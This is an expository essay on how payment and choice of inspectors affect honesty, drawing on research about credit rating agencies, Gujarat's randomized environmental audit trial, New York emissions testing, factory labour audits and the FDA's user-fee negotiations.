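*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also allows the agency to lie. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good, meaning it never defaults, or bad, meaning it sometimes does. The agency receives a private signal about which it is, and the signal is right more often than not. The agency then shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. Some investors understand everyone's incentives, while others trust whatever rating they see, perhaps because, like some pension fund managers, their pay depends little on how the investment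 performs.

An issuer will not pay for a bad rating, so an honest agency with a bad signal earns nothing. If the agency gives a good rating instead, it collects the fee but risks its reputation. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell whether the agency lied, and that they ignore a liar's ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates when

fee > e × d × R,

where e is the accuracy of its signal, d is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and R is the value of the future profits it would lose. This is the inequality for the dam inspector with the chance of exposure spelled out. If the signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, lying pays whenever the fee exceeds 18% of R.

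Booms weaken both restraints on the agency. Defaults are rarer, so the agency is less likely to be caught inflating ratings. More investors also take ratings on trust, because checking an investment seems less worthwhile when most investments do well. Issuers can sell an overrated security to these investors at a high price and so can afford a larger fee. The agency also has more reason to inflate ratings for a large or frequent issuer.

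Bolton and colleagues then add a second agency. Suppose both are honest and each is right 90% of the time. A single agency would mistakenly approve a bad investment 10% of the time, but with two agencies the issuer would have at least one good rating to publish 19% of the time. Sophisticated investors account for this, but trusting investors do not. In the model, two honest agencies leave society worse off than one, even though they produce more information.

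That conclusion holds only if a large enough share of investors is trusting. If all investors were sophisticated, nobody would gain from shopping and a second opinion could only help. Competition would also be worthwhile if it made agencies honest, since two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. The model understates the agencies' incentive to inflate, because investors can rarely prove after a default that an agency lied. The agency can blame its statistical model or an unforeseeable recession.

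### Catering

Economists call it catering when an agency bends its own standard to win business. An agency has little reason to cater unless the issuer can shop elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, who led a team at Moody's that rated complex securities, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

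Rating shopping and catering call for different remedies. Requiring issuers to disclose every opinion they sought would let investors correct for shopping among honest agencies, but it would not help if agencies inflate their ratings to please issuers, because every opinion disclosed may already be inflated.

Wang and Xu (2015), in *Race to the Top*, model rating agencies that compete for a publication fee, which goes only to the agency with the highest rating. Each agency inflates its ratings more as the number of competitors grows. If agencies can publish ratings that the issuer did not choose, each inflates less as the number of competitors grows, because inflating is then certain to damage an agency's reputation, while its chance of winning the fee falls with each additional competitor.

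### Fitch and corporate bonds

Fitch's growth let researchers observe how competition affects ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

Becker and Milbourn used these differences to examine how S&P and Moody's responded between 1995 and 2006. They compared changes in the two agencies' ratings across industries, allowing for trends common to all industries and for permanent differences between them. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, S&P's ratings of firms were about 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to one firm in five moving up a notch. After they also controlled for the firm's identity and finances,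 the effect fell to about one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds rated by S&P or Moody's, the effect was about one bond in seventeen.

The ratings also became less informative as they rose, which suggests that better information does not explain the increase. They tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Only about 1% of the observations, fewer than 200, were followed by a default, so the exact ratios are less certain than the direction of the difference.

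Shopping cannot easily explain these results, because S&P and Moody's rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States and publish the ratings whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but could not suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits a good reputation would bring, giving the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations. On this account, Fitch's arrival made R smaller in the inequality above. The finding is hard to reconcile with Wang and Xu's model, which predicts that competition lowers inflation when agencies publish regardless of the issuer's wishes.

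Becker and Milbourn examined whether Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that were changing in ways that also affected ratings. They found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted default as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak, so it had not simply moved into industries where default was hard to foresee. They also used Fitch's share in 1995 to predict its later growth, since later events could not have influenced the 1995 share.

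Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used Becker and Milbourn's measure of competition, Fitch's market share, but corrected differently for unobserved influences on each industry. They found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Becker and Milbourn's reported effect is small enough that a modest flaw in their controls could account for much of it. For ordinary corporate bonds, the case that competition for issuers' fees inflates ratings is plausible but unsettled.

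Competition has had different effects elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance companies, whose ratings became more informative because S&P began competing with the established agency, A.M. Best. Griffin and colleagues cite a study by Xia which found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when Egan-Jones began to cover the same firms. Investors paid Egan-Jones, so it had no reason to win over issuers by offering higher ratings than S&P, and investors could use its ratings to check S&P's. For ratings of governments, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The effect of a new competitor therefore seems to depend on who pays it and how it tries to win business.

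### Structured debt before 2008

Catering is easier to study in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A bank pools debts and divides them into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the junior tranches first, so the senior tranche can earn a AAA rating even if the underlying debts are risky. Each agency uses a model to work out how large the AAA portion can safely be, and the bank wants it as large as possible. Outsiders cannot easily produce an unsolicited rating because the bank controls the information needed for one.

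Griffin and colleagues assembled data on 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. S&P and Moody's had both rated 85% of these tranches by value, although many should have carried only one major agency's rating if banks had mainly been hiding bad opinions. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value.

Investors demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on CDOs that only one of the two agencies had rated. Griffin and colleagues estimate that even a 0.04-point difference was worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal, three times the fee of roughly $500,000 for a new rating. Banks therefore had a good reason to get two AAA ratings.

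CDOs with one rating were less likely than those with both to suffer an "event of default", a breach of terms set out in advance, such as a missed interest payment. Their odds of a breach were a little over a third of those for CDOs with both ratings, after allowing for the year, the type of collateral and the interest investors had demanded. The difference came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Single-rated CDOs were only about 11% of the total and may have been unusual in other ways, but the result is the opposite of what shopping among honest agencies would produce.

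Earlier research on the securities held inside CDOs had suggested rating shopping, because securities with a single rating had more downgrades. Griffin and colleagues reply that the data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, and that the research did not follow the CDO tranches themselves.

Griffin and colleagues compared the two agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly those defaults would be correlated differed by 57%. Differences this large should often have led the agencies to approve AAA tranches of different sizes, yet they nearly always gave the same tranche the same rating.

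Moody's and S&P reached agreement by departing from their models. When Moody's model supported a AAA portion 10 percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P approved about 7 points more than its own model supported. When S&P's model supported the larger portion by the same margin, Moody's approved about 3.5 points more than its own model supported. Although the agencies did not discuss deals with each other, bankers could tell one what the other was prepared to accept.

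An agency might have had good reasons to depart from its model, such as confidence in a CDO's manager. Bankers also seem to have designed deals around Moody's model more often than S&P's. S&P's adjustments would then follow Moody's model even if nobody pressured S&P. In support of this, S&P also tended to approve less than its model allowed when Moody's model was stricter.

Later downgrades help distinguish these explanations. Adjustments made for good reasons should have made ratings more reliable, but CDOs with larger upward adjustments later had larger downgrades. Also, when S&P had originally judged a CDO's collateral to be riskier than Moody's had, it later downgraded that CDO more severely than Moody's did. This looks like agencies returning to their first opinions once they no longer needed to win the deal. However, the agencies themselves decide on downgrades, so these are weaker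 evidence than missed payments would be. Griffin and colleagues also had to reconstruct Moody's model results, which Moody's does not disclose. Even so, matching ratings, conflicting assumptions and poor performance are difficult to explain together without a good deal of catering.

### Letting a board choose the agency

If agencies inflate ratings because issuers choose them, one remedy is to have someone else choose the agency. In May 2010 the US Senate approved an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board, overseen by the SEC, that would assign an agency to give each structured security its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for the rating, but agencies could no longer have won that work by promising a better grade.

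The final Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, left out the board and told the SEC to study the idea, then to set up an assignment system if it judged one appropriate. The SEC reported in December 2012. Griffin and colleagues noted a few months later that some observers expected little reform to follow. The SEC held a public discussion in 2013 but did not establish a board.

Theory offers some support for the proposal. In Wang and Xu's model, agencies report truthfully when a third party pays them. Bolton and colleagues find that requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings and the issuers' opportunity to shop for them. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, the three main agencies were to charge for their initial work whether or not the issuer used the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this stops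 agencies from inflating ratings, but issuers can still hide bad ones unless the law makes agencies publish every rating.

An agency with guaranteed income, however, has less reason to do careful work. A board could send more business to agencies with accurate records, but it would have to wait years for enough defaults to judge their accuracy, and a recession could make a careful agency look bad. Regulators could inspect the agencies' methods instead, but they would then need much of the expertise they hire agencies to supply.

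Issuers could also buy more ratings after receiving the assigned one. Investors could at least compare these with a rating the issuer had not selected, and see whether purchased ratings were systematically higher. But if capital rules accepted the higher rating, the assigned one would do little to protect an insurer's policyholders. Governments have tried assignment in other fields, including environmental auditing, where it was tested in a randomized trial in Gujarat, India.

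Disclosure would be less disruptive. Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their assumptions, fees and any departures from their models. Baghai and Becker suggest that issuers report what they pay rating agencies, much as companies report their audit fees. Such disclosure would help outsiders detect bias, but it would not help a buyer who is content with an inflated rating.

### Private ratings of insurers' loans

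Such buyers matter in insurers' private credit, which agencies often rate in private letters that only the borrower and the investors see. Rival agencies and the public cannot compare the rating with another opinion, and the borrower can consult several agencies without outsiders knowing.

This can cause trouble even if the insurer is not fooled. As with the bonds that Egan-Jones rated, the insurer may welcome an inflated rating because of the capital rules, so telling it how many opinions the borrower sought would change nothing. The risk falls on policyholders, who never see the letter, and on the state funds that cover part of their losses if the insurer fails.

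The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, has its own credit analysts but generally accepts an approved agency's rating in place of their assessment. Its rules require insurers to file private rating letters and, for newer investments, a report explaining the agency's reasoning. In 2024 the NAIC amended its manual for valuing insurers' investments to let its analysts challenge, from January 1, 2026, a rating that differed from their own view by three notches or more.

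This gives the regulator an independent opinion, which Dodd-Frank's unused assignment system would have provided for structured debt. But the threshold is high. If honest agencies typically err by one notch, a borrower that picks the best of three opinions gains less than a notch on average, so the analysts would seldom have grounds to object. They are more likely to catch an agency that caters aggressively to borrowers than a borrower that shops for ratings.

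## Inspectors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect

The Indian state of Gujarat has tried assigning auditors to factories, an approach the United States never tried with rating agencies and bonds. A lottery decided which factories came under the new rules. Researchers also measured the pollution themselves, so they could check an auditor's report within weeks instead of waiting years for something to go wrong.

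### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

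The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The required measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking them all. The board made so little use of the reports that industry went to court, without success, to have the audits abolished.

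### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The new system applied to 233 of them, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 factories. The factory had to accept this auditor and could no longer dismiss an auditor over a bad report or shop for a cheaper one. A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per factory regardless of the findings, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. The researchers had raised this money themselves, so the factories did not pay for these audits even indirectly.

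Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by testing for the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when. In the first year, inaccurate auditors faced no stated penalty, though they might have feared losing future work.

In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

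All four changes affect the earlier inequality, F > p × L, the condition under which leniency is profitable. Random assignment and a fixed fee shrink F, the future income that an auditor can win by being lenient. Re-measurement raises p, the chance of exposure, to well above 20% for an auditor that falsifies results repeatedly. If it does so at ten factories, each with an independent 20% chance of a check, it has only an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8 to the tenth power). Accuracy pay raises L, the loss from exposure, and so does a generous fee, because an auditor that loses its certificate then loses more income.

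### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules. The legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

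Readings just below a limit do not prove fraud, because factories may clean up only as far as the law requires, or regulators may have set a limit that suits the factories. But in either case, the colleges' readings should have clustered just below the limit too. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

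Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at these factories were within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The auditors therefore reported about two-thirds fewer readings over the limit than the colleges did. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

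Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both the old and new rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement is not explained by the possibility that honest firms may have been keener to join the new scheme.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed the factories in both groups and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average where the new rules had applied. The fall came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates the study's result for air.

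The size of the fall is also uncertain because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11. They think the extreme readings are real, since the same factories had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the board to act on them.

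### Limits of the experiment

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. Auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee under the new rules, so the move to a central pool itself changed both who paid them and how much they were paid.

Accuracy pay began in the second year, but auditors under the new rules already reported higher pollution in the first, so accuracy pay cannot explain the whole effect. Their reported pollution then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, with no similar jump under the old rules. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect, but auditors also learned around then how they had scored in the first year, and knowing they were being scored may have made them more careful.

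Tentative evidence suggests that re-measurement mattered too. Late in the study, auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules if one of their readings had recently been checked. They had not previously expected checks at those factories.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the checks. If nobody checked, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe. If the fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford the measurements.

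The trial lasted only two years, and the people re-measuring might eventually start colluding with auditors. Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a typical year under either system, a problem that better auditors cannot fix.

### Adoption since the trial

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organization that helped fund the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to factories at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require checks on auditors' work. Factories pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price. J-PAL's description of these rules doesn't include measurements of how accurate the audits have been since.

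India's national government introduced its own Environment Audit Rules in 2025, partly because nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes the random assignment of projects to auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit.

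### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

In New York State, drivers take their cars to private garages for a compulsory emissions test. The state sets the price, at the time about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A garage earns little from the test but may earn thousands of dollars from a loyal customer's repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

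*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one in a hundred failing cars passing instead. The first rival raised the pass rate by about three times the average for each extra rival.

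Nobody re-tested the cars, so Bennett and colleagues inferred that the extra passes were improper. They looked at 442 garages that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, and had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages, which suggests that busy areas do not simply have cleaner cars. If anything the rates fell, which suggests that the study's controls miss some local differences.

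Cheating was also easier with cars from 2000 or earlier. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets indicators that take time to set again. The rules allowed two unset indicators on these older cars but only one on newer cars. More competition between garages raised pass rates for the older cars and barely affected the newer ones. This fits with cheating, although older cars also fail more often, which gives a garage more opportunities to be lenient.

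New garages, which needed to attract customers, responded to rivals several times as strongly as established garages did. Competition had no detectable effect for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

### Labour audits in factories

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands require their suppliers to meet standards on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and hire auditors to check. The audit is paid for sometimes by the brand and sometimes by the factory or its agent. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

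The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so the study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of payment. It compares audits of the same factory at different times, adjusting for the auditors' experience and training and the factory's number of previous audits. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

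Short and colleagues were testing how the make-up of the audit team affected its findings, and included who paid for the audit mainly as a control. People in the industry told them that a factory's record did not determine who paid. Still, a brand that makes its suppliers pay may care less about the results, and auditors may know it. The effect of who paid was also similar in size to some effects of the team's make-up. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer.

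These figures compare audits with one another, not with actual conditions. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard. If auditors miss many problems no matter who pays them, the 8% figure understates how unreliable the audits are.

### Payment, choice and re-checking

Who chooses the inspector seems to matter more than who pays. In New York, local garages all charge drivers the same fixed fee, but they become more lenient as it gets easier for drivers to go elsewhere. In the labour audits, where the brands kept most of the control, changing who paid made only a modest difference. The comparison is rough because the three studies measure different things in different industries.

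Re-checking inspectors' work seems nearly as important as who chooses them, and perhaps just as important. New York's motor vehicle department audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, and afterwards revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But that was about one audit for every thousand emissions tests, whereas the colleges in Gujarat re-measured one reading in five.

Industry money may therefore do limited harm if firms cannot choose the inspector, change the fee or withhold it. The Gujarat trial did not test this directly, because researchers supplied the money. Gujarat's present system would be a better test, since factories again pay for audits but software picks the auditor. Re-measuring pollution at a sample of these factories would show whether the audits have stayed accurate. The results would also help in assessing proposals to pay auditors of AI developers from industry-funded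 pools.

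## How drug companies negotiate the fees that fund the FDA

Every five years, drug companies negotiate as a group over how much they will pay the FDA and what they will get in return. Unlike Gujarat's factories, which once chose their auditors, drug companies cannot choose their regulator.

### The 1992 bargain

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) introduced user fees in 1992. At the time, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that wants the law renewed. The act reserved the fees for drug review, and the FDA used them to clear its backlog.

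For most new drugs, the FDA now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority applications within six. The Chamber puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. A few very slow reviews raise an average more than a median, so comparing these medians with the 29-month average somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

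A company gets no refund if the FDA decides late, so its main recourse is to press for better performance in the next negotiation. The fees at first paid only for the FDA's review of applications, but negotiations have extended them to also cover advice during a drug's development and safety monitoring after approval.

### How the FDA calculates the fees

The law sets a base amount for the FDA's total fee income and a formula for adjusting it each year. The table shows the calculation for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

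| Component | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Base amount | 1,434.38 |
| Inflation (5.03%) | 72.17 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | 4.00 |
| Increase in workload | 0 |
| New posts agreed in 2022 | 4.86 |
| Topping up the reserve | 0 |
| Other costs of the 2022 agreement | 40.63 |
| **Target** | **1,556.04** |

The FDA has to raise 20% of the target from new applications and 80% from drugs already on the market. For 2026 it divided the applications' share, $311.2 million, by the 66.5 full-fee applications it expected, to set a fee of $4,682,003. An application that requires no clinical data on safety or effectiveness costs half as much. Companies also paid $442,213 for each approved product. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five product fees per application.

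Both fees fell for fiscal year 2027. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 for each marketed product. The agency had expected to lower its fees because it was collecting more than it spent. It must lower them when its reserve exceeds 14 weeks of operating costs, according to FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*.

Many applicants pay no fee. The law exempts most applications for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, and small companies can get a waiver for their first application. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA received the equivalent of 68 full-fee applications and excused another 51 from the fee.

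As with other compulsory levies, little of the FDA's income depends on any single decision. The FDA keeps a company's application fee even if it rejects the drug. Approval leads to annual fees, but the FDA calculates its revenue target first and then divides it among the products it expects, so one more product mainly lowers the fee for the others. However, a lasting rise in applications or meetings allows the FDA to collect more.

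### What Congress must contribute

Congress must maintain its own funding for the FDA and specify the amount of the fees in its annual spending law. The funding rule sets minimums for the agency's overall budget for salaries and expenses and for the public money it spends on drug review. Each minimum equals the 1997 level adjusted for inflation.

The FDA spent $399.0 million of public money on drug review in fiscal year 2025, well above the legal minimum of $287.6 million, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Public funding has grown faster than the law requires, but fees have grown much faster. They covered 7% of the program's cost in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), and 77% in 2025, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion.

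The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress contributes a minimum amount to drug review, but that minimum does not limit the industry's share. In 2025, Congress could have cut its contribution by $111 million and the FDA could still have collected the fees. If companies had made up the difference, they would have covered 84% of the cost of drug review.

In fiscal year 2023, fees of all kinds supplied just over 46% of the budget for the whole agency, which also regulates food, tobacco and medical devices. Several foreign drug regulators depend on industry even more. In a 2022 investigation for the BMJ, a medical journal, Maryanne Demasi put the industry's share at 96% for Australia's regulator, 89% for the European Medicines Agency, 86% for Britain's and 85% for Japan's, but only about half for Canada's. Companies' bargaining power depends not only on these shares but also on who sets the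 fees and whether they expire.

In the current negotiations, the FDA asked to change some of the public spending conditions. Gingery (2026) reported in *Industry Says Spending Trigger Changes Could Make US FDA More Fee-Dependent* that companies objected because the changes could make the agency more dependent on fees. Their interests partly overlapped with those of people who worry about industry influence, since public money also limits what companies have to pay.

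### How a renewal works

The current negotiations concern fiscal years 2028 to 2032. They would produce the eighth version of the program, PDUFA VIII.

1. **Public meeting.** The FDA held one on July 14, 2025. It had already invited patient and consumer groups, health professionals and academics to sign up for a separate series of consultations.
2. **Closed talks with industry.** These began on November 4, 2025. Trade associations for drug, biotechnology and nonprescription medicine companies sent their own staff and people from members such as Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen. A steering committee met alongside smaller groups on finance, manufacturing, safety and other subjects.
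3. **Published minutes.** The FDA posts summaries of the talks, often after a delay. It released its summary of an early November meeting on December 2, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA floats user fee cuts for early-stage US trials*.
4. **Patient and consumer meetings.** The FDA held seven of these, separately from its talks with industry.
5. **Commitment letter.** On August 14, 2026 the FDA published a proposed letter setting out its goals. Changes to the fees themselves require legislation.
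6. **Public comment.** The FDA held another public meeting on September 16 and accepted written comments until October 16.
7. **Congress.** The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027, more than eight months before the present law expires.

The FDA and industry settle their agreement before outsiders can comment on the complete version. Congress has generally accepted their terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service.

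The FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a log of the negotiations, lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, but only three with patient and consumer groups. The count somewhat exaggerates the difference because the industry talks were split by subject. But companies exchanged proposals and counterproposals with the FDA, while the other groups gave their views.

The last patient and consumer meeting, on May 20, 2026, lasted half an hour, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). Officials confirmed the talks with industry had ended. Participants asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law as well as the letter. Officials agreed to consider this but noted that it would depart from past practice.

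### Why expiry gives companies leverage

The FDA needs a new law every five years to keep collecting the industry fees that pay for most of its drug review. Many of its other fees are permanent. If the drug fees were too, the agency could keep collecting them even if companies were dissatisfied with its performance. Congress can renew the fees without the industry's agreement, but a bill that companies oppose is likely to move more slowly.

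A long delay in renewing the fees would leave the FDA short of money. At the end of fiscal year 2025, its available reserve would have covered about 11.5 weeks of fee-funded operations. The president signed the previous renewal on September 30, 2022, the day the old authority expired. The FDA then pleaded with companies to pay early to help it avoid a financial crisis, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

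Companies would also suffer if the fees lapsed, because slower reviews would delay their sales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to act well before the deadline. Companies therefore could not very credibly threaten to let the program collapse. Their leverage probably comes more from the FDA's need for an early agreement that they will help get through Congress.

Politicians can use the deadline too. Congress can hardly let the fees lapse, so members attach other changes in drug regulation to the renewal bill. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House or Congress would be tempted to use the PDUFA VIII renewal as a bargaining chip.

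### What each side wanted from the current round

The FDA made the most contentious proposal in November 2025, when it suggested using the fees to bring more phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, to the United States. Companies would pay less if they ran these trials in the United States and more if they ran them abroad. The FDA also raised the idea of a yearly charge on companies that developed drugs abroad, once they had applied to test them in people in the United States.

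Industry negotiators said they too wanted more early trials in the country, but doubted the yearly charge was feasible. They also objected to charging some applicants three times as much as others. According to FDA minutes, they thought this would be "excessively punitive" and would harm the program's wider finances. They made a counterproposal in late February 2026.

By April the FDA had moved from a $10 million penalty for first trials abroad to a $2 million discount for first trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The proposal released in August would halve the fee for applications that include data from at least one phase 1 trial based in the United States and begun after October 1, 2027, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment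 Letter* (2026).

If Congress keeps setting the target first, other companies will pay for the discount, not the FDA. If the trial has to be the drug's first in humans, few applications are likely to qualify for the discount before the agreement ends in 2032, because most drugs spend longer than that in trials.

The government still obtained a fee that favours American trials, and only companies based in the United States would remain eligible for the small-business waiver. Companies tried to pair the trial incentive with broader measures but failed, according to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*. The FDA also secured a new charge on orphan drugs. A company that had been exempt from the application fee because its drug treated a rare disease would pay half the full fee when it first sought approval to sell the drug for a common disease.

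Companies wanted fees to grow more slowly and a clearer account of how the money was spent. They had some reason to ask, since the FDA's financial plan showed fee-funded pay falling from $972 million in fiscal year 2025 to $910 million in 2026 while unspent fees accumulated. In February the FDA told them about the use of fee money for severance and related payments. Industry negotiators pursued the details through separate channels, according to FDA finance minutes.

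The FDA later agreed to spend money set aside under a new reserve arrangement only on hiring and keeping drug review staff. Companies also wanted to shrink the reserve, which current law keeps between 10 and 14 weeks of operating costs. They proposed 9 to 11 weeks, the FDA insisted on 10 to 12, and the companies accepted.

Companies had asked for regular technical meetings about the program's finances. The FDA says it proposed making room for these by ending its commitment to hold a public meeting on the subject, though it would publish minutes of the technical meetings. Companies would get a better view of the accounts, while everyone else would have to read about the discussions afterwards.

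The letter keeps the existing review timetable but would give companies more help in avoiding rejection, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary from the biotechnology trade association BIO. Companies could discuss their factories with the FDA three to six months before applying, and again if an inspection found problems that might block approval. The FDA could then extend its deadline once, by three months, to allow time to resolve the problems. It would also give priority to companies' questions about the trials meant to provide the main evidence that a drug works.

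Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described the new agreement as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor and to fund less hiring. The 2022 agreement paid for 352 new posts.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. A senior FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect the user fee renewal, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Hobbs thought the new majority would defend normal procedure at the FDA more firmly, provided the industry could help get the renewal passed.

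### Do companies write the FDA's goals?

Critics can point out that companies spend months negotiating their regulator's goals in private, and that Congress rarely changes the result. Consumer groups entered this round with a list of demands for "radical transparency", according to a notice carried with Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII*.

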